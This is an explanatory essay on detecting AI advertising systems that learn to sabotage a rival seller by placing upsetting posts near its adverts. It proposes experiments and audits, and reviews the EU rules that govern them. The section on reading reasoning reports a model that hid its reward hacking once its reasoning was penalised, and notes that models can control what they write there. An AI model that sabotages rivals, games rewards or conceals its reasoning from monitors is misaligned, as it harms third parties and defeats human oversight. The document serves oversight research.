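The bookshop guards against a misleading result. Upsetting posts might keep people scrolling, and a system that had learned this would scatter them everywhere, including next to B. Let *p*<sub>B</sub> be the share of feeds with an unpleasant post beside B's advert and *p*<sub>S</sub> the share with one beside the bookshop's. A measure of learned sabotage is then

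$$D = (p_B - p_S)_{\text{linked}} - (p_B - p_S)_{\text{cut}}$$

where "linked" refers to the second reward in the table and "cut" to the third. Suppose that under the linked reward the system puts unpleasant posts beside B in 30% of feeds and beside the bookshop in 12%. Under the cut reward, the figures are 13% and 12%. *D* is then 18 − 1, or 17 percentage points. If the system had only been scattering upsetting posts, *D* would be close to zero.

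Each reward would need several training runs, because the same training can produce a habit in some runs and not in others. If a quarter of runs led to sabotage, the chance of seeing no sabotage would be about 24% with five runs and about 6% with ten. The amount of computing should be manageable. A single run in El and Zou's experiments took one or two hours on one graphics processor, although a system that learns from repeated rounds of feedback would need longer.

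The researchers should also record how often the system puts something unpleasant beside B before any training. If it never does, RL has nothing to reinforce, and the researchers could learn little about the reward from a finding of no sabotage. They could also give another group of untrained agents the same controls and a plain instruction to sell kettles. The vending machine results suggest that some of these agents might try to undermine B without training on sales.

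In a last version, A's system would control only its own advert, as in El and Zou's study. If misrepresentation rose less in the versions where the system also controlled B's surroundings, the system would have been using sabotage partly as a substitute for lying. Sabotage and misrepresentation could also rise together.

Training would require so many choices that simulated shoppers would have to make most of them. This is a serious weakness because AI readers don't respond to surrounding text as people do, so A's system could learn an arrangement that works on simulated shoppers but not on real ones. El and Zou's gains carried over to people, but those gains came from the wording of a pitch, so they don't show that placement effects would too.

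Researchers would therefore have to confirm the harm with human participants. One group would see feeds that the trained system had arranged, and another would see the same adverts and posts in a random order. Everyone would then choose a kettle. If the choices normally split about evenly, the experiment would need around 1,600 people per group to detect a drop of five percentage points in B's share, and around 10,000 to detect a drop of two. The researchers could look for an association effect by inviting the same people back a week later and showing them B's advert in neutral surroundings.

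## How oversight could detect sabotage that no single message reveals

Suppose a platform's reviewer checks messages one at a time and approves A's accurate advert, B's advert, and a true story about a kitchen fire that A's system paid to promote.

Those three items could appear in two feeds. In one, the fire story sits directly above B's advert. In the other, it appears twenty posts further down, between a recipe and a football result. A reviewer who judges each message separately has to give both feeds the same verdict, because they contain the same messages. Even if only one feed reduces B's sales, a more careful reviewer or a better AI judge would still miss the difference by judging each message separately.

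A single unpleasant post next to one of B's adverts is weak evidence of sabotage, because it often happens by chance. If one post in ten is unpleasant, and each advert has one post above it and one below, about 19% of B's adverts will have an unpleasant neighbour. The rate over many feeds is much better evidence. If B's adverts had an unpleasant neighbour 30% of the time and a bookshop's adverts 19% of the time, about 250 feeds of each kind would usually be enough to detect the gap. Similarly, forty food poisoning posts that mention B might be a campaign, though one alone would not be evidence of it.

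Wei and colleagues based their penalties on a list of forbidden strategies. Adding "placing upsetting content beside a rival" to such a list might only teach the system to draw attention away from B with gripping posts that upset nobody. Account signals, such as the coordination that Tang and colleagues used to trace a promotional network, could show that several accounts work for A, but not what those accounts do to B.

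### A placement experiment

A high rate of unpleasant neighbours doesn't show that A's system caused them or that they cost B anything. An experiment could show both. It would work like this:

1. Freeze A's system, so that it can't learn or adapt during the test.
2. Define "near B's message", for example as the posts directly above and below B's advert and the comments underneath it.
3. Divide shoppers at random into four groups. For two of them, A's system runs A's campaign as usual. For the other two, a neutral policy runs it, using the same stock of adverts and posts but choosing and placing them at random.
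4. Under each policy, allow one group's feeds to show A's items near B's advert. In the other group's feeds, bar them and fill the gaps with ordinary posts.
5. Count B's sales among everyone in each group, including people who never scrolled as far as B's advert. (A's placements might affect how far people scroll, so leaving those people out could bias the result.)
6. Subtract, as in the formula below.

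$$H = (Y_{A,\text{allowed}} - Y_{A,\text{barred}}) - (Y_{N,\text{allowed}} - Y_{N,\text{barred}})$$

*Y* is B's sales per 10,000 shoppers, and the subscripts *A* and *N* stand for A's system and the neutral policy. Here are some invented results:

| Who runs A's campaign | Items allowed near B | Items barred near B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's system | 180 | 196 | −16 |
| Neutral policy | 194 | 200 | −6 |

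B sells 16 fewer kettles per 10,000 shoppers when A's system can put items near B's advert. Even randomly chosen items reduce B's sales by 6, because anything near the advert takes up some attention. *H* is therefore −10, meaning that the way A's system chooses and places items near B's advert reduces B's sales by 10, or about 5%.

Comparing only the two groups where items can appear near B would give a loss of 14 sales, but four of those are not caused by what appears near B. The same loss of four occurs in the barred groups, perhaps because A's system is better than the neutral policy at choosing which of A's adverts to show.

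Subtracting one difference from another doubles the variance, so the earlier rule of thumb becomes 32*p*(1 − *p*)/*δ*² shoppers per group. With a purchase rate of 2%, detecting a loss of 10 sales per 10,000 takes about 627,000 shoppers per group, or 2.5 million in all. Even then, the 95% interval would run from about 3 to 17 lost sales per 10,000. If the true loss were 2 sales per 10,000, which seems more plausible for an ordinary news story, the experiment would need about 63 million shoppers. A regulator could therefore have good evidence that unpleasant posts cluster around B's adverts without being able to tell whether they reduce B's sales.

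### Why single views are the wrong unit

Keeping each shopper in one group throughout the experiment avoids two problems with randomising each view of B's advert separately, although one shopper can supply dozens of views. First, a shopper buys one kettle, perhaps days after seeing the advert several times, so nobody can assign the sale to a particular view. Second, a shopper who saw the fire above B's advert on Monday may still be uneasy on Tuesday, when the advert appears in pleasant surroundings. The comparison group then includes some of the harm, so the experiment underestimates it.

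Sometimes even that isn't enough, because shoppers in different groups affect one another. Suppose B also uses automated advertising. If people who see the fire stories stop clicking on B's advert, B's software may spend more of its budget on people who don't see them. B's sales in the barred group then rise, and the experiment exaggerates the harm. Shoppers also share screenshots and talk about brands with people in the other group. In these cases the experimenters would have to randomise whole towns or regions.

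This costs a great deal of precision, because people in the same town tend to differ from people elsewhere in similar ways. The required number of shoppers grows by a factor of

$$1 + (m-1)\rho$$

where *m* is the number of shoppers per town and *ρ* is the share of the variation in purchases that lies between towns. If a typical town's purchase rate is about 0.3 percentage points away from the average of 2%, *ρ* is roughly 0.0005. With 10,000 shoppers per town, the factor is about 6, and the experiment grows from 2.5 million shoppers to 15 million in 1,500 towns. Adjusting for each town's sales before the test would bring the number down.

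The design also misses some kinds of harm. If A's system responds to being barred by attacking B elsewhere, B's sales fall in the barred group too, and the difference between the groups shrinks. The food poisoning posts don't need to be near B's advert to hurt its sales. To measure their effect, the experimenters would have to randomise which shoppers can see those posts anywhere, then count B's sales over the following weeks.

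The experiment is far easier to run with an AI reader. An auditor can repeatedly give an assistant the same question and the same pages, with either A's forum post or a neutral post of the same length. About 400 runs of each kind would be enough to detect a fall from 50% to 40% in how often the assistant recommends B. If the assistant keeps no memory between runs, each run can be a separate unit. The auditor would still need many different questions, since one odd question could produce a large effect by itself.

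### Whether the placement would pay if B lost nothing

A loss of 10 sales per 10,000 shoppers doesn't prove sabotage either. A's system may have put a good advert for A's kettle beside B's, and shoppers may have preferred A's kettle.

Competition lawyers face a similar difficulty, because a dominant company can take customers from a rival by making a better product or by shutting the rival out of shops. Pate, a former head of the US Justice Department's antitrust division, describes a proposed solution called the "no economic sense" test. A court would ask whether, given what the company knew at the time, its conduct made economic sense even if it did not reduce competition. Pate recommends a 2006 article by the economist Gregory Werden as a clear defence of the test. The legal test concerns companies that hold or seek a monopoly, and A may do neither, so here the test serves only to sort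 suspicious actions from innocent ones.

For the two kettle sellers, the question is whether an action would have paid if B had lost nothing by it. "Lost nothing" has to mean that shoppers respond to B's message as well as they would have otherwise, or the test would condemn even a better photograph. (A path-specific objective builds much the same calculation into the reward.)

Suppose A's system considers three actions. Each costs £2,000 and brings in 200 extra sales at a profit of £15 per sale, for a net gain of £1,000.

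| Action | Extra sales if the response to B stayed the same | Profit after costs in that case |
|---|---|---|
| Promote the fire story to people who see B's advert | 0 | −£2,000 |
| Run A's adverts near B's | 180 | +£700 |
| Promote the fire story with a line about A's automatic switch-off | 140 | +£100 |

The fire story fails the test because it makes sense only if it hurts B. A's adverts appear near B's because both companies want to reach people who are shopping for kettles. They pass the test, since A would want to reach those people even if B's advert worked as well as ever. The cheap kettle that follows B's expensive one passes for the same reason.

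The action with the line about the automatic switch-off also passes the no-economic-sense test, which exposes a weakness in the test. The action would earn A £100 without any harm to B, but £900 of its actual £1,000 profit comes from that harm. An auditor would do better to report that share than a pass. The US Department of Justice's *Competition and Monopoly* discusses this test alongside four others, including one that balances a company's good and bad effects, and notes that there is no agreement on which to use. This action would probably fare worse under a balancing test.

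Sabotage is also hard to detect when it takes little effort or money. If A comments under B's advert, it makes hardly any sacrifice that an auditor could notice. The auditor would have to ask what else the account could have done, such as posting about A's own kettle.

What A's system "knew at the time" can also be hard to establish. A company's emails and forecasts record what it expected. Some persuasion systems predict the reward of each possible action before choosing one, and A could save those predictions so that an auditor could recalculate them with the response to B held fixed. But a system that learned by trial and error may choose actions without predicting their results. The auditor would then have to use a simulated market to make rough estimates of figures like the 180 and 140 sales.

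### Hiding B from A's system

An auditor can avoid estimating profits by testing whether A's system makes different placements when it doesn't know where B is.

The auditor would run a frozen copy of the system on a large set of recorded feeds. In half of them, the system would receive accurate information. In the other half, the auditor would swap the labels on B's advert and the bookshop's, so that the system mistook each for the other. Information about the shoppers, including their interest in kettles, would stay the same. Swapping the labels is safer than removing them, because a system may behave strangely when something it normally receives is missing.

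Suppose the system puts unpleasant posts beside B's advert in 28% of feeds when the labels are right and 12% when they are swapped. A's adverts appear near B's in 40% of feeds with the right labels and 38% with swapped ones. The placement of the unpleasant posts therefore depends on which advert is labelled as B's, while the placement of A's adverts hardly does, as one would expect if the system were showing them to people who want kettles.

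A drop like this does not prove sabotage, because A's system might have a legitimate reason to use information about B, such as to avoid paying for a position beside a cheaper kettle. A change in where A's own adverts appear is therefore weaker evidence of sabotage than a change in where the system puts fire stories.

The auditor could also make the opposite mistake, because the system could infer where B is from other clues. For example, B may always advertise at seven in the evening, or the shoppers' data may include visits to B's website. The system would then keep targeting B with the labels swapped, and the auditor would wrongly clear it. But hiding every such clue would make A's honest adverts move too, because visits to B's website also show who wants a kettle.

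The check is easier to run than retraining the system in a market where A can't gain from B's losses, because it works on a finished system. But it reveals less, since it can show that A's system treats B differently but not whether it does so because B's losses raise the system's reward. The system could have learned the same behavior from a coincidence in old sales data.

For now, this check is a proposal. Most of the trained persuaders had no information about a rival that they could hide. The page-rewriting model built by Sourirajan and colleagues reads competing pages, so researchers could try the check on it, although it can change only its own page.

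### Reading the system's reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning before they act. If A's system wrote "a fire story here should make B's advert less effective", an auditor could learn its purpose from that sentence, without data from millions of shoppers or a simulated market. Written reasoning is therefore worth checking, but developers may also be tempted to penalise the system for writing such sentences.

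Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives evidence of what can go wrong. During one training run, a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well. The shortcuts were a form of reward hacking, earning a high score without doing the task as intended. According to results quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), words related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, but features associated with hacking became 26% more common in the model's solutions. The share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start of training to 36.4% by the end.

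Suppose the number of shortcuts rose by the same 26%, so that every 100 at the start became 126 at the end. The unmentioned ones would have risen from about 11 to 46, while the mentioned ones would have fallen only from 89 to 80. Someone reading the reasoning would have seen slightly fewer shortcuts even though the total had risen.

The penalty on the reasoning probably caused the change. In a comparable run after Google had stopped applying the penalty to the reasoning, the model mentioned its shortcuts about as often at the end as at the start. The evidence is limited, though, because Google analysed one small run that was not part of any production model, and the task wasn't persuasion. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) presents the episode as an example of why Google doesn't penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

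If A's managers penalised every mention of harm to B, they might get the same result. The sentence about making B's advert less effective would disappear, but the fire stories might remain. It would be safer to let auditors read the reasoning without using their findings to set the reward.

Even without such a penalty, a model may be able to control what it writes in its reasoning. Cheng reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro, an earlier Google model, scores higher on a test of this ability than all current models, and that nobody knew this when it came out because the test didn't exist yet. This ability doesn't show that a model actually leaves anything out, but it makes reasoning with no sign of sabotage weaker evidence than it looks.

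More fundamentally, a system can learn a tactic without ever putting it into words. Software that only chooses positions in a feed may write no reasoning. A language model might write "local news does well in the evening, so promote this story near household products", which is a sensible plan and may be its real reason. If that plan happened to put fire stories above B's advert, and A's sales rose, training would reinforce the action whatever reason the model had given. An auditor would find nothing wrong with the reasoning and would have to look for evidence in where the stories appear.

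### Who holds the records

These checks need records that no single organisation has:

| Record | Holder |
|---|---|
| A working copy of A's system, its actions, rewards and written reasoning | A, or the supplier of its software |
| What each shopper saw, in what order, and which account posted it | The platform |
| B's sales | B |
| The pages an assistant read before it answered | The assistant's provider |

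B can see its own sales falling and the comments under its advert, but it can't see what appeared above the advert on each user's phone. The platform controls what people see, so it could run the placement experiment if B supplied its sales figures. But the platform would need A's help to hide B from A's system. A could run that check alone, but it has little reason to look for a problem that earns it money.

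B could sue and ask a court for the records, but in the Media Matters case the order for deleted posts came more than two and a half years after X sued, and a kettle campaign would be long over by then.

### What advert archives and researchers can see

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) gives outsiders more access than that. Its strictest rules cover "very large" platforms and search engines, meaning those that about 10% of the EU's population use each month. These rules now cover ChatGPT, one of the most popular AI readers. Peers (2026) reports in *Digital Services Act* that ChatGPT, which the Commission classed as a search engine, joined the list in August 2026, along with Reddit.

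Wolters and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2025), in *The EU Digital Services Act*, explain that platforms must be open about the adverts they show, and that very large platforms must also keep a public archive of them. People who see an advert must be able to tell that it is one and who is behind it. If A pays to promote the fire story, shoppers should therefore see A's name on it. Some may wonder why a kettle company is advertising a kitchen fire, which raises the chance of backlash, but only among shoppers who read the label.

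Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)* reproduces the list of what the archive must contain. For each advert, the list includes its content, the person or company behind it, who paid, when it ran, the main targeting criteria and how many people it reached. It does not include the content shown next to the advert. The platform must keep each entry until a year after the advert last appeared.

The archive would still show an investigator that A had promoted stories about kitchen fires, and perhaps that A aimed them at the same kind of people as B's adverts. It would not show that the stories appeared above B's adverts. It would also omit unpaid comments from A's accounts, unless A had declared them as commercial posts. If a platform removes an advert for breaking the law or the platform's own rules, the public archive must leave out the advert's content, sponsor and payer.

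Researchers can ask for much more detailed data under Article 40 of the DSA. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2050* (2025), which sets out the procedure, gives examples that include "individual-level content exposure", comments, advert targeting, data on how a platform personalises its recommendations, and the results of its A/B tests (experiments that show different versions to different users). A record of what each person saw could reveal what appeared next to B's advert, if it preserved the order of the posts. The examples don't mention order or position on the screen, but they aren't a complete list, so researchers could ask for both.

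Existing records would be enough to compare what appeared next to B's adverts with what appeared next to the bookshop's. The placement experiment also needs someone to change what people see. Article 40 lets researchers ask for data, including data from a platform's past experiments, but doesn't let them order a new experiment. Regulators can require a platform to explain how it designs and tests its algorithms, but this power doesn't cover A's software, because A is only a customer of the platform.

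Researchers must also be independent of commercial interests, as Prighter shows, so B can't apply and would struggle to pay someone to apply on its behalf. Their research must concern "systemic risks", which the DSA describes in terms such as illegal content, fundamental rights, public health and elections. A study of one company's lost kettle sales would be very unlikely to qualify. A study of whether persuasion systems weaken rival parties' messages before an election would have a much better chance, and a study of whether such systems mislead consumers across a whole platform might too.

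Another difficulty, according to *Regulating a floating signifier* (Annabell, 2026), is that the DSA never defines "data", and platforms tend to interpret the word as aggregated, anonymous datasets that they have prepared in advance. Such datasets would be useless for detecting this kind of sabotage, because a table might show that 40,000 people saw the fire story and 60,000 saw B's advert without showing whether anyone saw one directly above the other.

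The system has also started slowly. DSA Observatory's *If at first you don't succeed* (2026) describes how a research team applied for TikTok data on 28 October 2025, the day the official portal opened. The Irish regulator, which handles TikTok because the company has its European base in Ireland, rejected the application the following February. It failed five of seven criteria, including proof of the team's independence from commercial interests.

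That regulator published guidance in February 2026. The law firm Matheson's *Article 40(4) of the Digital Services Act* noted afterwards that the regulator had still not used its power to request data from a platform for researchers. In May, officials met the platforms to prepare for the first requests, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). X is further behind. Executive Digest's *Plataforma X tem seis meses para cumprir exigências da UE de transparência* (2026) reports that in July the Commission accepted X's plan for meeting its duties on transparency and researcher access, and gave it six months to carry it out. That period ends in January 2027.

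### What the AI Act and the political advertising rules would reach

Even with perfect records, it isn't clear that A would have broken a rule written for AI. Article 5 of the EU's AI Act, which has applied since February 2025, prohibits AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The ban applies only if the technique aims to materially distort people's behaviour, or does so, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The technique must also cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to.

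The reference to effects helps B because a regulator wouldn't have to prove that anyone at A wanted to distort shoppers' decisions. But the regulator might still have to show that the technique was "purposefully" manipulative, and that word is hard to apply to behavior that a system learned from sales figures.

The requirement of significant harm is a bigger problem for B. A shopper who buys A's kettle instead of B's has probably lost very little. B's lost sales probably wouldn't count, since the text refers to harm to persons and groups of persons. According to the Act's introduction, ordinary, lawful advertising is also not in itself harmful manipulation. If A and B sold medicines, and the tactic led patients to give up an effective one, the case would be much stronger.

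The EU amended parts of the AI Act in 2026 through the Digital Omnibus. Morrison Foerster's *European Digital Compliance* (2026) covers the revised timetable and the Act's new transparency duties, which are mainly about telling people when they are dealing with an AI system or looking at certain kinds of AI-generated content. A shopper who read on a label that AI had written A's advert still wouldn't know why there was a fire story above B's.

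Political campaigns face stricter rules. An EU regulation on political advertising, most of which has applied since October 2025, requires political adverts to carry a label that names the sponsor, along with information about funding and targeting. It covers messages from parties and candidates, and other messages designed to influence a vote. If a party paid to promote a true crime story to people who were about to see its opponent's advert, the story would probably count as a political advert and need the party's name on it. The label would make hidden sabotage harder, but it wouldn't mention the opponent's advert, and the regulation doesn't prohibit the arrangement.

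Meta and Google stopped selling political adverts in the EU in autumn 2025, just before the rules took effect. A party's persuasion system would therefore have to rely more on ordinary posts and comments on those companies' platforms, which leave fewer public records than adverts do.

Other reviewers could borrow the concept of a campaign from the political rules. The original proposal, which EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2021)731* reproduces in part, defined a political advertising campaign as a series of linked adverts with common preparation, sponsorship or funding, and the final regulation kept the concept. A platform that grouped A's posts this way could review together forty mentions of B beside food poisoning. It would still have to add the feeds in which the posts appeared, because a list of A's posts doesn't show what was next to B's advert.
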